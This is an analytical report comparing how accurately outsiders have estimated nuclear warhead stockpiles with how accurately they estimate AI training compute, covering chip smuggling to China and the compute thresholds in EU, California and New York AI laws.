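The Federation of American Scientists' *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency* reports that the US stockpile held 3,750 warheads in September 2020, after the military had retired 967 in the previous six years. Adding these gives an official figure of 4,717 for 2014.

An error of about 10 percent was a good result given the secrecy of the 1980s. Some of the excess may have been retired warheads, which the official count leaves out. But the growth Norris and colleagues had predicted didn't happen. The stockpile hardly changed for three years after 1985 and then shrank to 21,392 warheads by 1990.

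The estimate of 5,200 dates from February 2009. Kristensen, in *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, noted that it was only 87 warheads off the official number for that September. If the stockpile declined steadily from 5,273 the previous September, it held about 5,210 warheads in February, only 10 more than the estimate. By the time of the disclosure, the researchers had a newer estimate of 5,100, which was 13 too low. The Federation's estimate of deployed strategic warheads was also close. In February 2009 it estimated that the United States had already cut them to the 2,200 allowed by a treaty with Russia. The State Department reported 2,126 for May, which Kristensen (2009), in *State Department Confirms FAS Warhead Estimate*, took as confirmation.

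### How hard were these tests?

The two most recent comparisons were fairly easy tests, since the researchers already had an official figure from a few years earlier and the stockpile had barely changed. Repeating the 2017 figure of 3,822 in 2020 would have been 1.9 percent too high, compared with 1.3 percent for the Federation's estimate. Repeating the 2020 figure in 2023 would have been off by two warheads, compared with 40 for the Federation's estimate.

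The estimate of 4,650 was also less accurate than the 2014 row suggests, because Kristensen and Robert Norris were already using it in early 2013. The Federation of American Scientists' *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency* reports that the stockpile fell by 1,133 warheads between 2012 and 2023, so it must have been 4,881 in September 2012. The estimate was 4.7 percent too low. Donald Cook's corrected percentage had seemed to confirm it, but the actual reduction by September 2012 was 84.4 percent, and a number rounded to 85 was too imprecise to reveal the error. The estimate became more accurate over the next two years mainly because the stockpile shrank toward it.

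Outside methods cannot detect small changes. The stockpile grew by 20 warheads between September 2018 and September 2019, but the Federation learned of it only from the official data and had to guess at the reason. The government may have counted newly produced low-yield warheads for submarines or returned some retired warheads to service.

### The retirements that outsiders missed

In May 2007 the Federation of American Scientists and the Natural Resources Defense Council estimated that the U.S. stockpile contained 9,938 warheads and would fall to 5,047 by the end of 2012. The official count was 7,853 in September 2006 and 5,709 a year later. If the stockpile shrank steadily between those dates, it held about 6,600 warheads in May 2007, and the estimate was about 50 percent too high. Kristensen's *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Today and Tomorrow* describes a later edition of the estimate, which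 still put the stockpile at 9,900.

The Bush administration announced in 2004 that it would cut the stockpile "nearly in half" by 2012, but kept the numbers and the schedule secret. The researchers assumed most of the retirements were still to come, but the stockpile had already fallen by 1,457 warheads in fiscal year 2004, and it fell by another 2,144 in fiscal year 2007. Retired warheads can stay intact in storage for years, and researchers can't tell from counting missiles and submarines that those warheads have left the stockpile.

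The estimate looks much better as a count of all intact warheads. In September 2014 the United States had 4,717 warheads in its stockpile and about 2,500 retired ones, or roughly 7,200 in total. Adding back the warheads it had dismantled since May 2007 gives the total inventory at that time. Official data show 1,004 dismantlements in fiscal years 2008 and 2009 and imply roughly 1,600 in the following five years. Another 200 or so probably fell between May and September 2007:

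7,200 + 1,600 + 1,004 + 200 ≈ 10,000

The researchers therefore estimated the number of intact warheads to within about 2 percent, but placed more than 3,000 of them in the wrong category. That error would have badly misled anyone who wanted to know how many weapons the military could use.

An official announcement probably corrected the mistake. In December 2007 the White House said it had met its goal five years early and ordered a further cut. NNSA (2008), the agency responsible for American warheads, described that cut as almost 15 percent. Kristensen, in *Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Secrecy And Confusion*, then put the stockpile at about 5,300. Half of the 2001 stockpile of 10,526 is 5,263, so a researcher with a good figure for 2001 needed only the announcement to get very close. The accurate estimates of 2008 and 2009 therefore depended a good deal on what the government had already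 said.

The forecast of 5,047 warheads for the end of 2012 was within 4 percent of the official count of 4,881 for September 2012. But the stockpile had fallen almost to the forecast level by September 2009, three years early, and the later cut took it below that level. Comparing only the 2012 figures hides how wrong the estimate was in the years before.

### Plans that governments didn't carry out

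Researchers have estimated the number of retired warheads less accurately than the size of the stockpile. The Federation estimated that 1,750 retired warheads were waiting to be dismantled in September 2020, but the government disclosed about 2,000, so the estimate was 12 or 13 percent too low. The Federation had assumed that dismantlement continued at around 300 warheads a year. The agency had promised in 2016 to speed up dismantlement by 20 percent, but the rate had fallen to 184 a year.

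The gap widened in the next disclosure, for 2023. The Federation had estimated 1,336 retired warheads, a third fewer than the official figure of about 2,000. The government had dismantled only 69 that year. Some of the difference may come from official rounding, because the government reported about 2,000 retired warheads in both 2020 and 2023, although it dismantled at least 207 in between and the stockpile hardly changed. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) still lists 1,342 for 2026, so either the notebook's total US inventory is several hundred warheads too low or the official figure is imprecise.

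In 2007, the Federation had erred in the opposite direction, expecting about 200 dismantlements when the government carried out 545.

British plans also misled researchers. Britain had intended to cut its stockpile to no more than 180 warheads by the mid-2020s, and SIPRI estimated 215 for 2020, down from an earlier official ceiling of 225. In 2021 the government instead announced a new ceiling of 260. The reduction apparently never happened, and SIPRI returned to an estimate of 225. If 225 was right all along, its 2020 estimate was 4 percent too low, but Britain no longer publishes the numbers needed to confirm this.

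France has provided even less of a test. In 2008 it declared that its arsenal would include fewer than 300 warheads. The current outside estimate of 290 is consistent with that limit, but researchers already knew the limit when they made the estimate.

### The Soviet arsenal

In 1993, Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, revealed a much larger error when he said that the Soviet arsenal had peaked at 45,000 warheads in 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arsenal Was Larger Than U.S. Thought* reported that this was 12,000 more than generally believed. The usual figure of about 33,000 was therefore 27 percent too low.

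In 1989 an outside group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, published a 433-page book that it called the first comprehensive tally of the Soviet stockpile. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Reported Phasing Out Older Warheads* reports that the book counted about 13,000 Soviet warheads on long-range weapons. If that count was also roughly right for 1986, more than two thirds of Mikhailov's 45,000 were shorter-range weapons or warheads in storage, which are much harder to count from outside.

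Mikhailov also said that Russia had more than 1,200 metric tons of highly enriched uranium, over twice the common estimate. The American government seems to have been surprised as well, since a year earlier it had announced a deal to buy 500 tons, apparently believing this was most of the supply. Anyone who used the common estimate to calculate an upper limit on Soviet warheads would have arrived at less than half the correct limit.

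Mikhailov's figure is hard to check, because it was a minister's statement and not a yearly series like the American one. Kristensen and colleagues seem to accept it. They put the world's warheads at 70,300 in 1986. The United States had 23,317 of these in its stockpile, which leaves about 47,000 for the Soviet Union and all other countries.

### The dispute over Russia today

Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official, believes that outsiders are making the same mistake again. His study for the National Institute for Public Policy, *How Many Nuclear Weapons Does Russia Have?* (2023), criticized the Federation's 2022 estimate that Russia had 5,977 warheads, including retired ones. Schneider wrote that Russia could have had about 6,000 warheads, but could also have had about 12,000.

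Part of the complaint is about documentation, and it is fair. The Federation of American Scientists gives a number for each type of weapon but rarely a source, so readers can't repeat most of the steps. A total like 5,977 also suggests a precision that nobody outside Russia can have, and journalists often quote it without a range.

Schneider also argues that the Federation underestimates how many warheads Russian missiles carry. Its figures come mostly from data declared under the START treaty, beginning in 1990, while Russian press reports credit newer missiles with two or three times as many. Schneider concludes that Russia could load up to 2,000 more warheads than the Federation allows for. Russia may have that capacity, but capacity is poor evidence of how many warheads a missile actually carries, as the half-filled American submarine missiles show.

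The treaty gave Russia a reason to limit the warheads on its missiles, but Schneider objects that the Federation simply assumed Russia complied. Inspections stopped in March 2020, so Russia could have added warheads without being detected. The State Department, however, judged with high confidence that Russia had undertaken no large-scale activity above the limits in 2024, although Russia might have exceeded the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads by a small number. By 2026 the Federation's own figures for Russian missiles came to 1,596 warheads, with 892 on land and 704 at sea.

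The widest disagreement is over tactical weapons, which are shorter-range weapons that no treaty has ever limited. Russia says it has cut them by 75 percent since Soviet times, and Schneider calculates that this leaves at least 5,000. His calculation assumes that the Soviet Union had at least 20,000, which outsiders can't confirm. Estimates in his sources run from 3,000 to over 10,000. *Atomic Accounting* (2012), from the British defense think tank RUSI, made the opposite criticism, that the usual figures might greatly overstate the number of tactical warheads Russia had assigned to usable launchers.

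Some of this disagreement is about what to count. At a symposium on the study, Schneider said that the Federation's table combined the warheads that long-range missiles could carry, an unclear category of tactical warheads, and retired warheads. The American government divides its warheads into active, inactive and awaiting dismantlement. This matters because an estimate based on launchers will miss any intact spares that Russia hasn't assigned to a launcher.

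Both sides have a stake in the answer. Schneider notes that Kristensen has advocated cutting the American arsenal to 500 weapons, and suggests that low estimates of the Russian stockpile serve that cause. Trachtenberg (2024), in *The Size and Characteristics of the Russian Nuclear Stockpile*, worries that low estimates weaken support for modernizing American weapons, which the institute favors. These motives are a reason to examine both sides' assumptions closely, but they don't show whose estimate is more accurate.

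Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) cover several of these points in the methods section of *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, without mentioning Schneider. They write that the tactical estimate "does not come with a high degree of confidence". Nearly all the launchers can also fire conventional weapons, so assigning a nuclear warhead to each would probably inflate the total. They add that most public information about Russian numbers comes from the American military, which tends to prefer worst-case estimates.

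### What the American figure for Russia settled

A partial test came in March 2026, when Richard Correll, head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that Russia had about 4,600 warheads, with 2,600 for long-range forces and up to 2,000 for shorter-range ones. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* calls this the command's first disclosure of its internal estimate. In 2011 and 2012, officials had given only a range of 4,000 to 6,500.

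*Russian nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) had put the stockpile at 4,309, 6 percent below Correll's 4,600. Schneider's upper figure of 12,000 would include retired warheads. Adding the Federation's figure of 1,020 retired warheads to Correll's number gives about 5,600, less than half of Schneider's figure.

A forecast that Schneider cited in support was also inaccurate. Schneider (2024), in *The 2024 Edition of the Federation of American Scientists’ Report*, quoted a 2017 news report that Russia would deploy 8,000 warheads by 2026, and a Pentagon official who said in 2019 that Russia was "going to 8,000 plus". The 8,000 figure was 74 percent above Correll's number, or 42 percent above it with retired warheads included.

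Schneider was right to object on one point, the Federation's reduction of its tactical estimate from 1,912 in 2022 to 1,816 in 2023 and 1,558 in 2024. Schneider saw no reason for the drop when Russia was relying more on nuclear weapons. After Correll's testimony, the Federation raised the estimate to 1,794, close to its 2023 figure.

Correll's figure is only an American estimate of Russia's arsenal. Schneider argues that the United States has underestimated Moscow's arsenal before, and Mikhailov's statement supports that. But if Russia had 12,000 warheads, an estimate of 5,600 would be a much larger intelligence failure than the one of the 1980s, and Strategic Command has little reason to make Russia look weak.

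### Numbers that agree because they share a source

The Federation's current total for Russia is 4,400 warheads, 4 percent below Correll's. Kristensen and colleagues revised their estimate to take account of Correll's number, so only their 2025 estimate, which differed from Correll's by 6 percent, can test their accuracy.

Officials can also take their figures from researchers. In November 2011, Pentagon official James Miller told Congress that Russia had 2,000 to 4,000 tactical warheads, attributing the range to "unclassified estimates". Schneider found only one earlier use of the range, by the head of the Arms Control Association, a private group, who had credited "various independent estimates". A few months after Miller's testimony, other officials presented the same numbers as the U.S. government's own view. The official range may therefore have come from outside estimates, in which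 case comparing the two would not test whether those estimates were accurate.

Private remarks by officials make it harder still to tell where an estimate came from. SIPRI once described its nuclear data as based exclusively on public material. Yet in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) cite a private communication from American officials for the claim that a Chinese submarine on patrol may carry nuclear warheads. That claim contributed to the estimate that China has deployed up to 34 warheads. The Federation's researchers likewise say in their notebook that they supplement public sources with private conversations whenever possible. These conversations probably make the estimates more accurate, but readers can't check what was said. Part of the researchers' success therefore reflects access to officials rather than public evidence.

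### Arsenals that nobody has checked

According to SIPRI, the United States, Britain and France are the only three of the nine nuclear-armed states that have ever declared the size of their stockpiles. The Federation estimates that they have 4,215 of the 9,745 warheads in the world's military stockpiles, or 43 percent. The other six states have never published a total that could be used to check outside estimates of the remaining 57 percent.

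| Country | Estimated stockpile, 2026 | Best available check |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | US estimate, and treaty data on deployed warheads until 2022 |
| China | 620 | US estimate |
| India | 190 | None from any government |
| Pakistan | 170 | None from any government |
| Israel | 90 | US intelligence estimates, already used in the figure |
| North Korea | 60 | Upper limit from nuclear material |

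China's most informative statement came in 2004, when it said it had the smallest arsenal among the nuclear-weapon states. Kristensen took this to mean fewer than 200 usable warheads, since Britain had declared that many in 1998. The inference was reasonable but depended on both governments counting warheads the same way.

For Israel and North Korea, the amount of nuclear material only loosely limits warhead estimates. Israel has produced enough plutonium for 100 to 200 warheads, and the estimate that it has 90 is based on its aircraft and missiles and on American intelligence. North Korea may have enough material for at least 90 warheads, and Kristensen and colleagues guess that it has assembled about 60. Either estimate could be off by 50 percent without anyone noticing for decades.

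Governments whose figures once allowed researchers to check their estimates are also releasing less. Russia and the United States no longer share New START data on their warheads, and France announced early in 2026 that it would no longer disclose the size of its arsenal. Kristensen and colleagues expect their confidence in the Russian numbers to decline until a new agreement restores the exchange of data.

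## Why is a training run harder to count than a warhead?

Outsiders have usually estimated the American warhead stockpile to within about 10 percent, and lately to within 2 percent. They have not shown nearly the same accuracy for the training compute of leading AI models. A training run is harder to count because it ends within months, leaves little physical trace and uses hardware that can do many other jobs. Secrecy explains only part of the difference, since governments hid their warheads too.

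### A lasting object and a passing event

A warhead lasts for decades, so researchers who miss it one year may still find it later. By contrast, pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took about 54 days on 2,048 chips. After a run ends, the developer uses the chips for other work and is left with only the model and its private records of the run.

Epoch AI studied 38 leading language models and found that training time had grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It also calculated that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods. The trend would reach that limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs give outsiders more time to notice a busy site, but don't help them determine what the site is being used for.

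Nuclear hardware is easier to interpret because most of it has one purpose. Researchers who found a Poseidon missile still had to guess how many warheads it carried, but it could hold only six to 14, so the highest possible count was about 2.3 times the lowest. A fleet of AI chips sets a much looser limit on the size of a training run. If DeepSeek had 50,000 chips, as two disputed estimates suggested, its V3 run used about 4 percent of them.

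Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power, whose fleets outsiders care about most, probably used less than half of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025. The rest probably ran smaller companies' language models, recommendation systems, and models for images, biology and robotics. The closest nuclear equivalent is a missile like China's DF-26, which can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads.

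### The cost of delay

Old evidence does little harm if the thing it describes hardly changes. The American stockpile shrank by just two warheads between September 2020 and September 2023. For something that grows steadily, the error from using an old figure is:

error factor = annual growth ^ (months of delay ÷ 12)

If training compute grows fivefold a year, a six-month-old figure is too low by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. The table compares this with other growth rates, including Epoch AI's estimate for chip sales. The last row covers a year in which the American warhead stockpile shrank unusually fast, so old figures would have been too high.

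| Quantity | Change in a year | Error after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5 times | 1.5 | 2.2 | 5 |
| OpenAI's computing capacity, 2023 to 2025 | 4 times | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| US warhead stockpile, fiscal year 2007 | Down 27 percent | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

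Even that 27 percent contributed to researchers' worst recorded error on the American stockpile.

Researchers can correct for delay by scaling up an old figure. The 90% interval for growth in training compute is four to six times a year, so multiplying a year-old figure by five would leave an error of at most a factor of about 1.25. This works for the overall trend but not for a particular model, since GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5 despite coming later. The growth rate is also becoming dated, because Epoch AI has only limited data on closed models released after early 2025.

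Warhead researchers also had decades of declassified stockpile figures and treaty data to learn from, while AI researchers have a few years of company statements, most of which describe chips, power or money. No government has published a series of training compute figures that AI researchers could use to check their assumptions.

### What public methods miss

The most basic gap is that outsiders can't see how the operator of a known data center divides its chips among training, experiments and serving users.

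A developer may also use several sites for one run. Epoch AI mentions this as a possible response once runs can't get any longer. The capacity of the largest site would then no longer limit the size of a run. Outsiders would have to add up the capacity of all the developer's sites, and they still wouldn't know which ones the run used.

Small sites are easy to overlook, and Epoch AI's database of data centers covers less than half of the world's AI capacity. Ownership records fill some of the gap. According to Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. But four of those five rent chips to other companies, which can be in other countries. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes Senator Tim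 Scott on reports that Chinese developers use American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. American rules generally allow such rentals, so even a perfect count of the chips inside China wouldn't give an upper limit on what Chinese developers could train.

Some chips also leave the recorded supply chain, so sales figures include them but list the wrong owner.

### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

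The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS used a statistical model to extrapolate this estimate from cases that journalists had reported. It also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock stated in the listings implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

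Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a later and higher estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be roughly a third of China's total computing power. Epoch combined estimates from two methods.

One method starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing on the way to their official buyers. These allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly nine tenths of them. Epoch allows for allegations that are false or overstated, then divides by the share of smuggling that it thinks has come to light:

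smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ detection rate

If half of the alleged chips reached China and a quarter of all smuggling has come to light, the result is:

282,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 560,000

The same calculation gives about 180,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 1.4 million at 10 percent. Epoch's fuller simulation has a median of 530,000 and almost the same range. The detection rate affects the result most, and it is largely a guess. Epoch drew on estimates that authorities detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud. It gives the top of its range for the detection rate as 80 percent in one place and 60 percent in another.

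The other method starts with the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch multiplies the number of sellers, 38 to 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could range from about 200 to 12,000. It then adds chips that buyers arranged to import themselves. This gives a median of 700,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, made a separate estimate by extending the CNAS figure to 2025. The published estimates, in H100-equivalents, are as follows.

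| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| Zakaria | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The medians are fairly close, but the estimates aren't independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, Epoch modeled its market method on CNAS's work, and all of the estimates draw on many of the same news reports. Much of the difference arises because Epoch thinks more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were powerful Blackwells.

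In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that Chinese customs data showed $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian data showed only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch calls the gap consistent with smuggling. Customs records can disagree for innocent reasons, such as when goods pass through a third country, but a sixfold difference is hard to explain that way.

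Searching public records for individual shipments reveals very little. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 chips. C4ADS says these numbers almost certainly understate the flow. The shipments it found are worth about half a percent as much as the servers in the largest criminal case.

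Researchers also cannot find smuggled chips by looking for a shortfall in the world total. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an accounting error that had inflated its total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent. The error was larger than Epoch's central estimate for all chips smuggled to China through 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's legal purchases from foreign suppliers at about 460,000 H100-equivalents.

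Even Epoch's low estimate of the number of smuggled chips is 17 times the number needed for a 100-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic. But sellers told reporters about orders of a few hundred or a few thousand chips, so the total is weak evidence of whether any one developer has enough.

### What prosecutors and Nvidia have disclosed

The largest diversion case became public in March 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. That is about 29,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch's conversion for this case, and the public learned of the alleged shipments ten months later.

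AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that the server maker is widely believed to be Super Micro, an American company that prosecutors haven't charged. In October the contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but no trial has yet tested how many servers reached China.

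Epoch's second-largest case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. On December 3, 2026, Jensen Huang told a Senate committee that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips to China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Huang blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, in which the chips came from "our customers' customers' customer".

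Huang also said that Nvidia hadn't found proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but that Megaspeed had blocked some inspections and Nvidia had stopped selling to it. Huang added that chips often stay in boxes for weeks or months before anyone installs them, so some of the 50,000 missing chips may have been in storage. If the manufacturer can't establish where the chips are, researchers with only public evidence are unlikely to find them.

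Five days later, prosecutors added Shuwei Shao as a defendant in the March case. Scribner (2026), in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, reports that Shao allegedly financed servers for Megaspeed and helped coordinate their shipment to China. The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law. The new charge complicates Epoch's total because Epoch treats Megaspeed and the buyer in the March indictment as separate companies. If some of the same servers appear in both cases, Epoch has counted them twice.

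### Why companies exaggerate or stay silent

A company that wants to impress investors has reason to announce large numbers. These mainly inflate estimates of computing capacity, because analysts use announced figures when they have nothing better. Plans can mislead as much as false claims. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic signed deals with Amazon and Google in April 2026 for several gigawatts that will arrive over multiple years. Anyone who counted that as already running would have credited Anthropic with several times the capacity it had.

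When developers stay silent for competitive reasons, the effect on estimates is less predictable. Researchers who use only published figures will probably underestimate the largest runs, while those who fill the gap by assuming a developer used its chips' full capacity will probably overestimate a typical run.

Chip sellers have a reason to play down smuggling, because evidence of it could lead to tighter export rules. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying to investors to justify sales to China. Huang says Nvidia has followed every export law. CNAS has the opposite incentive, because it uses its estimate to argue for a larger enforcement budget. Researchers who assume that chips stay with their recorded buyers will underestimate China's computing power. Epoch's ownership data left out smuggled chips until April 30, 2026, which made China's total about a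 third too low by Epoch's own central estimate.

### Where AI is easier to observe

A handful of companies supply most of the world's AI chips and publish accounts, while no government publishes comparable accounts for warheads. The chip companies' accounts make some estimates very timely. On November 4, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Broadcom had shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, equivalent to 2 million H100s. At the rate chip sales are growing, a five-week delay causes an error of only about 9 percent.

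The largest AI sites are also easy to spot. A warhead fits in a truck, whereas a gigawatt data center needs its own substations and cooling plant, and often a public permit for its generators. Securities filings provide another check, because companies can face lawsuits and penalties for misleading investors in them. SpaceX's prospectus gave a much lower figure for Colossus 2 than Musk's post had. Anyone can also test a released model, which no outsider can do with a warhead.

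Much of this openness is American. In China, outsiders know less about the hardware but often more about the models, because developers such as DeepSeek publish parameter and token counts. The best evidence on hardware and on models therefore mostly concerns different companies, so researchers can rarely use one to check the other. Using data up to January 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of the largest language models grew 2.9 times a year in China and 4.8 times elsewhere, though its coverage of Chinese models may be worse.

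## Are public estimates good enough for compute thresholds in law?

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that place duties on developers of AI models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. Developers can calculate their training compute from their own records, but outsiders can only estimate it.

### The thresholds

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Its developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, uses a much lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, as a rule of thumb for which models count as general-purpose.

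*Article 52* of the EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will, whichever comes first. Companies have to reserve chips for a large run in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before pretraining begins.

In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus package. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays the rules for high-risk AI systems but leaves Articles 51 to 55 unchanged, including the compute threshold and the duty to notify. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models and fine developers up to 3 percent of their annual worldwide turnover. It prefers to begin with technical talks, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (European Commission).

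California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Compute used to retrain a model counts toward the total, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold, as did an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers to report training runs above the threshold to the federal government.

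### How the Commission wants developers to count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the rules for counting training compute. They don't bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the law, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Developers may use operation counting or the hardware-time method, and operations count equally in every number format. The result must be accurate within 30 percent, in the developer's best judgment. A reported 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore mean anything from 1.4 to 2.6 × 10²⁵. The developer must give the figure to two significant digits in its notification and describe the method.

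Most of the guidance concerns what belongs in the total.

| Compute used for | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and post-training | Yes |
| Writing training data that isn't public, including discarded data | Yes |
| Training an earlier model whose parameters the new one starts from | Yes |
| Writing training data that anyone can download | No |
| Training a larger model whose output teaches this one | No |
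| Training separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Experiments that only taught the researchers something | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

These rules settle a case that Epoch AI had left open, in which a large model generates training text for a smaller one. If GPT-4.5 generated data for GPT-5, OpenAI would count the compute used to generate that data but not the compute used to train GPT-4.5. Including the compute for discarded data could add a lot to some totals. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, but counts the compute for all 100. Outsiders rarely know how much data a developer discarded.

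The Frontier Model Forum agrees with the Commission about number formats and repeated calculations. It would let developers ignore small operations that together change the total by less than 5 percent. It also wants them to report only the best variant of each base model every six months. The Commission instead treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of pretraining as work on the same model. The compute from that work is added to the model's total, so a model released below 10²⁵ FLOP can cross the threshold later through further training.

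A company that modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties if its own training uses more than a third of the original compute, or about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk drops to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the legal threshold. An estimate of the original compute can therefore affect the company's legal duties. But the Commission refers these companies to the same counting rules, including the 30 percent margin, and an outside estimate of a closed model is unlikely to fall within that margin.

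### How often would an outsider classify a model correctly?

Epoch AI's public list, which ends in mid-2025, has 33 models that Epoch believes were trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch thinks another 22 were below that threshold but can't rule out that they exceeded it. For some of these, the estimate's interval extends above 10²⁵. For others, Epoch had too little information to make an estimate, but the model ranked high on leaderboards and its developer had enough chips to exceed the threshold.

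Suppose that an outsider estimates a model's training compute at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU threshold. The chance that the true figure exceeds 10²⁵ depends on how uncertain the estimate is. Because the errors are multiples, the calculation uses logarithms and assumes that the logarithm of the true value follows a bell curve centered on the estimate. On such a curve, 90 percent of the area lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the center. If the 90% interval is a factor of k either way, then:

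standard deviation = log₁₀(k) ÷ 1.645

chance of exceeding the threshold = Φ(log₁₀(estimate ÷ threshold) ÷ standard deviation)

Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. For an error factor of 10, the standard deviation is 1 ÷ 1.645, or 0.608. The logarithm of 2 is 0.301, so the threshold is 0.301 ÷ 0.608 = 0.495 standard deviations below the estimate. Φ(0.495) is 69 percent. The table gives the results for Epoch's three grades.

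| Estimate | Within a factor of 3 | Within a factor of 10 | Within a factor of 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the threshold | 15% | 31% | 37% |
| Equal to the threshold | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 times the threshold | 85% | 69% | 63% |
| 5 times | 99% | 87% | 78% |
| 10 times | Over 99% | 95% | 86% |

For a 95 percent chance that a model is above the threshold, its compute estimate has to be at least the threshold multiplied by the estimate's error factor. This is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a confident estimate, 10²⁶ for a likely one and 3.1 × 10²⁶ for a speculative one. The true chance may be slightly lower for models near the threshold. Developers train many more small models than large ones, so an estimate just above the threshold is more likely to be too high than too low.

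Of the 33 models on Epoch's list, 25 have numerical estimates, and 14 of those estimates are no more than three times the threshold. If the list's three grades correspond to error factors of 3, 10 and 31, about 19 of the 25 models would be expected to be above the threshold and about six below it. Some of the 22 models that Epoch couldn't rule out are probably above it too. If a quarter of them are, the list's total is about right, but it misclassifies about a dozen models.

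The American threshold is harder to apply because fewer models are far above it. Epoch's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, gives only a 58 percent chance that the model exceeds the 10²⁶ threshold. GPT-5 probably falls between the two thresholds, based on the range of totals calculated earlier.

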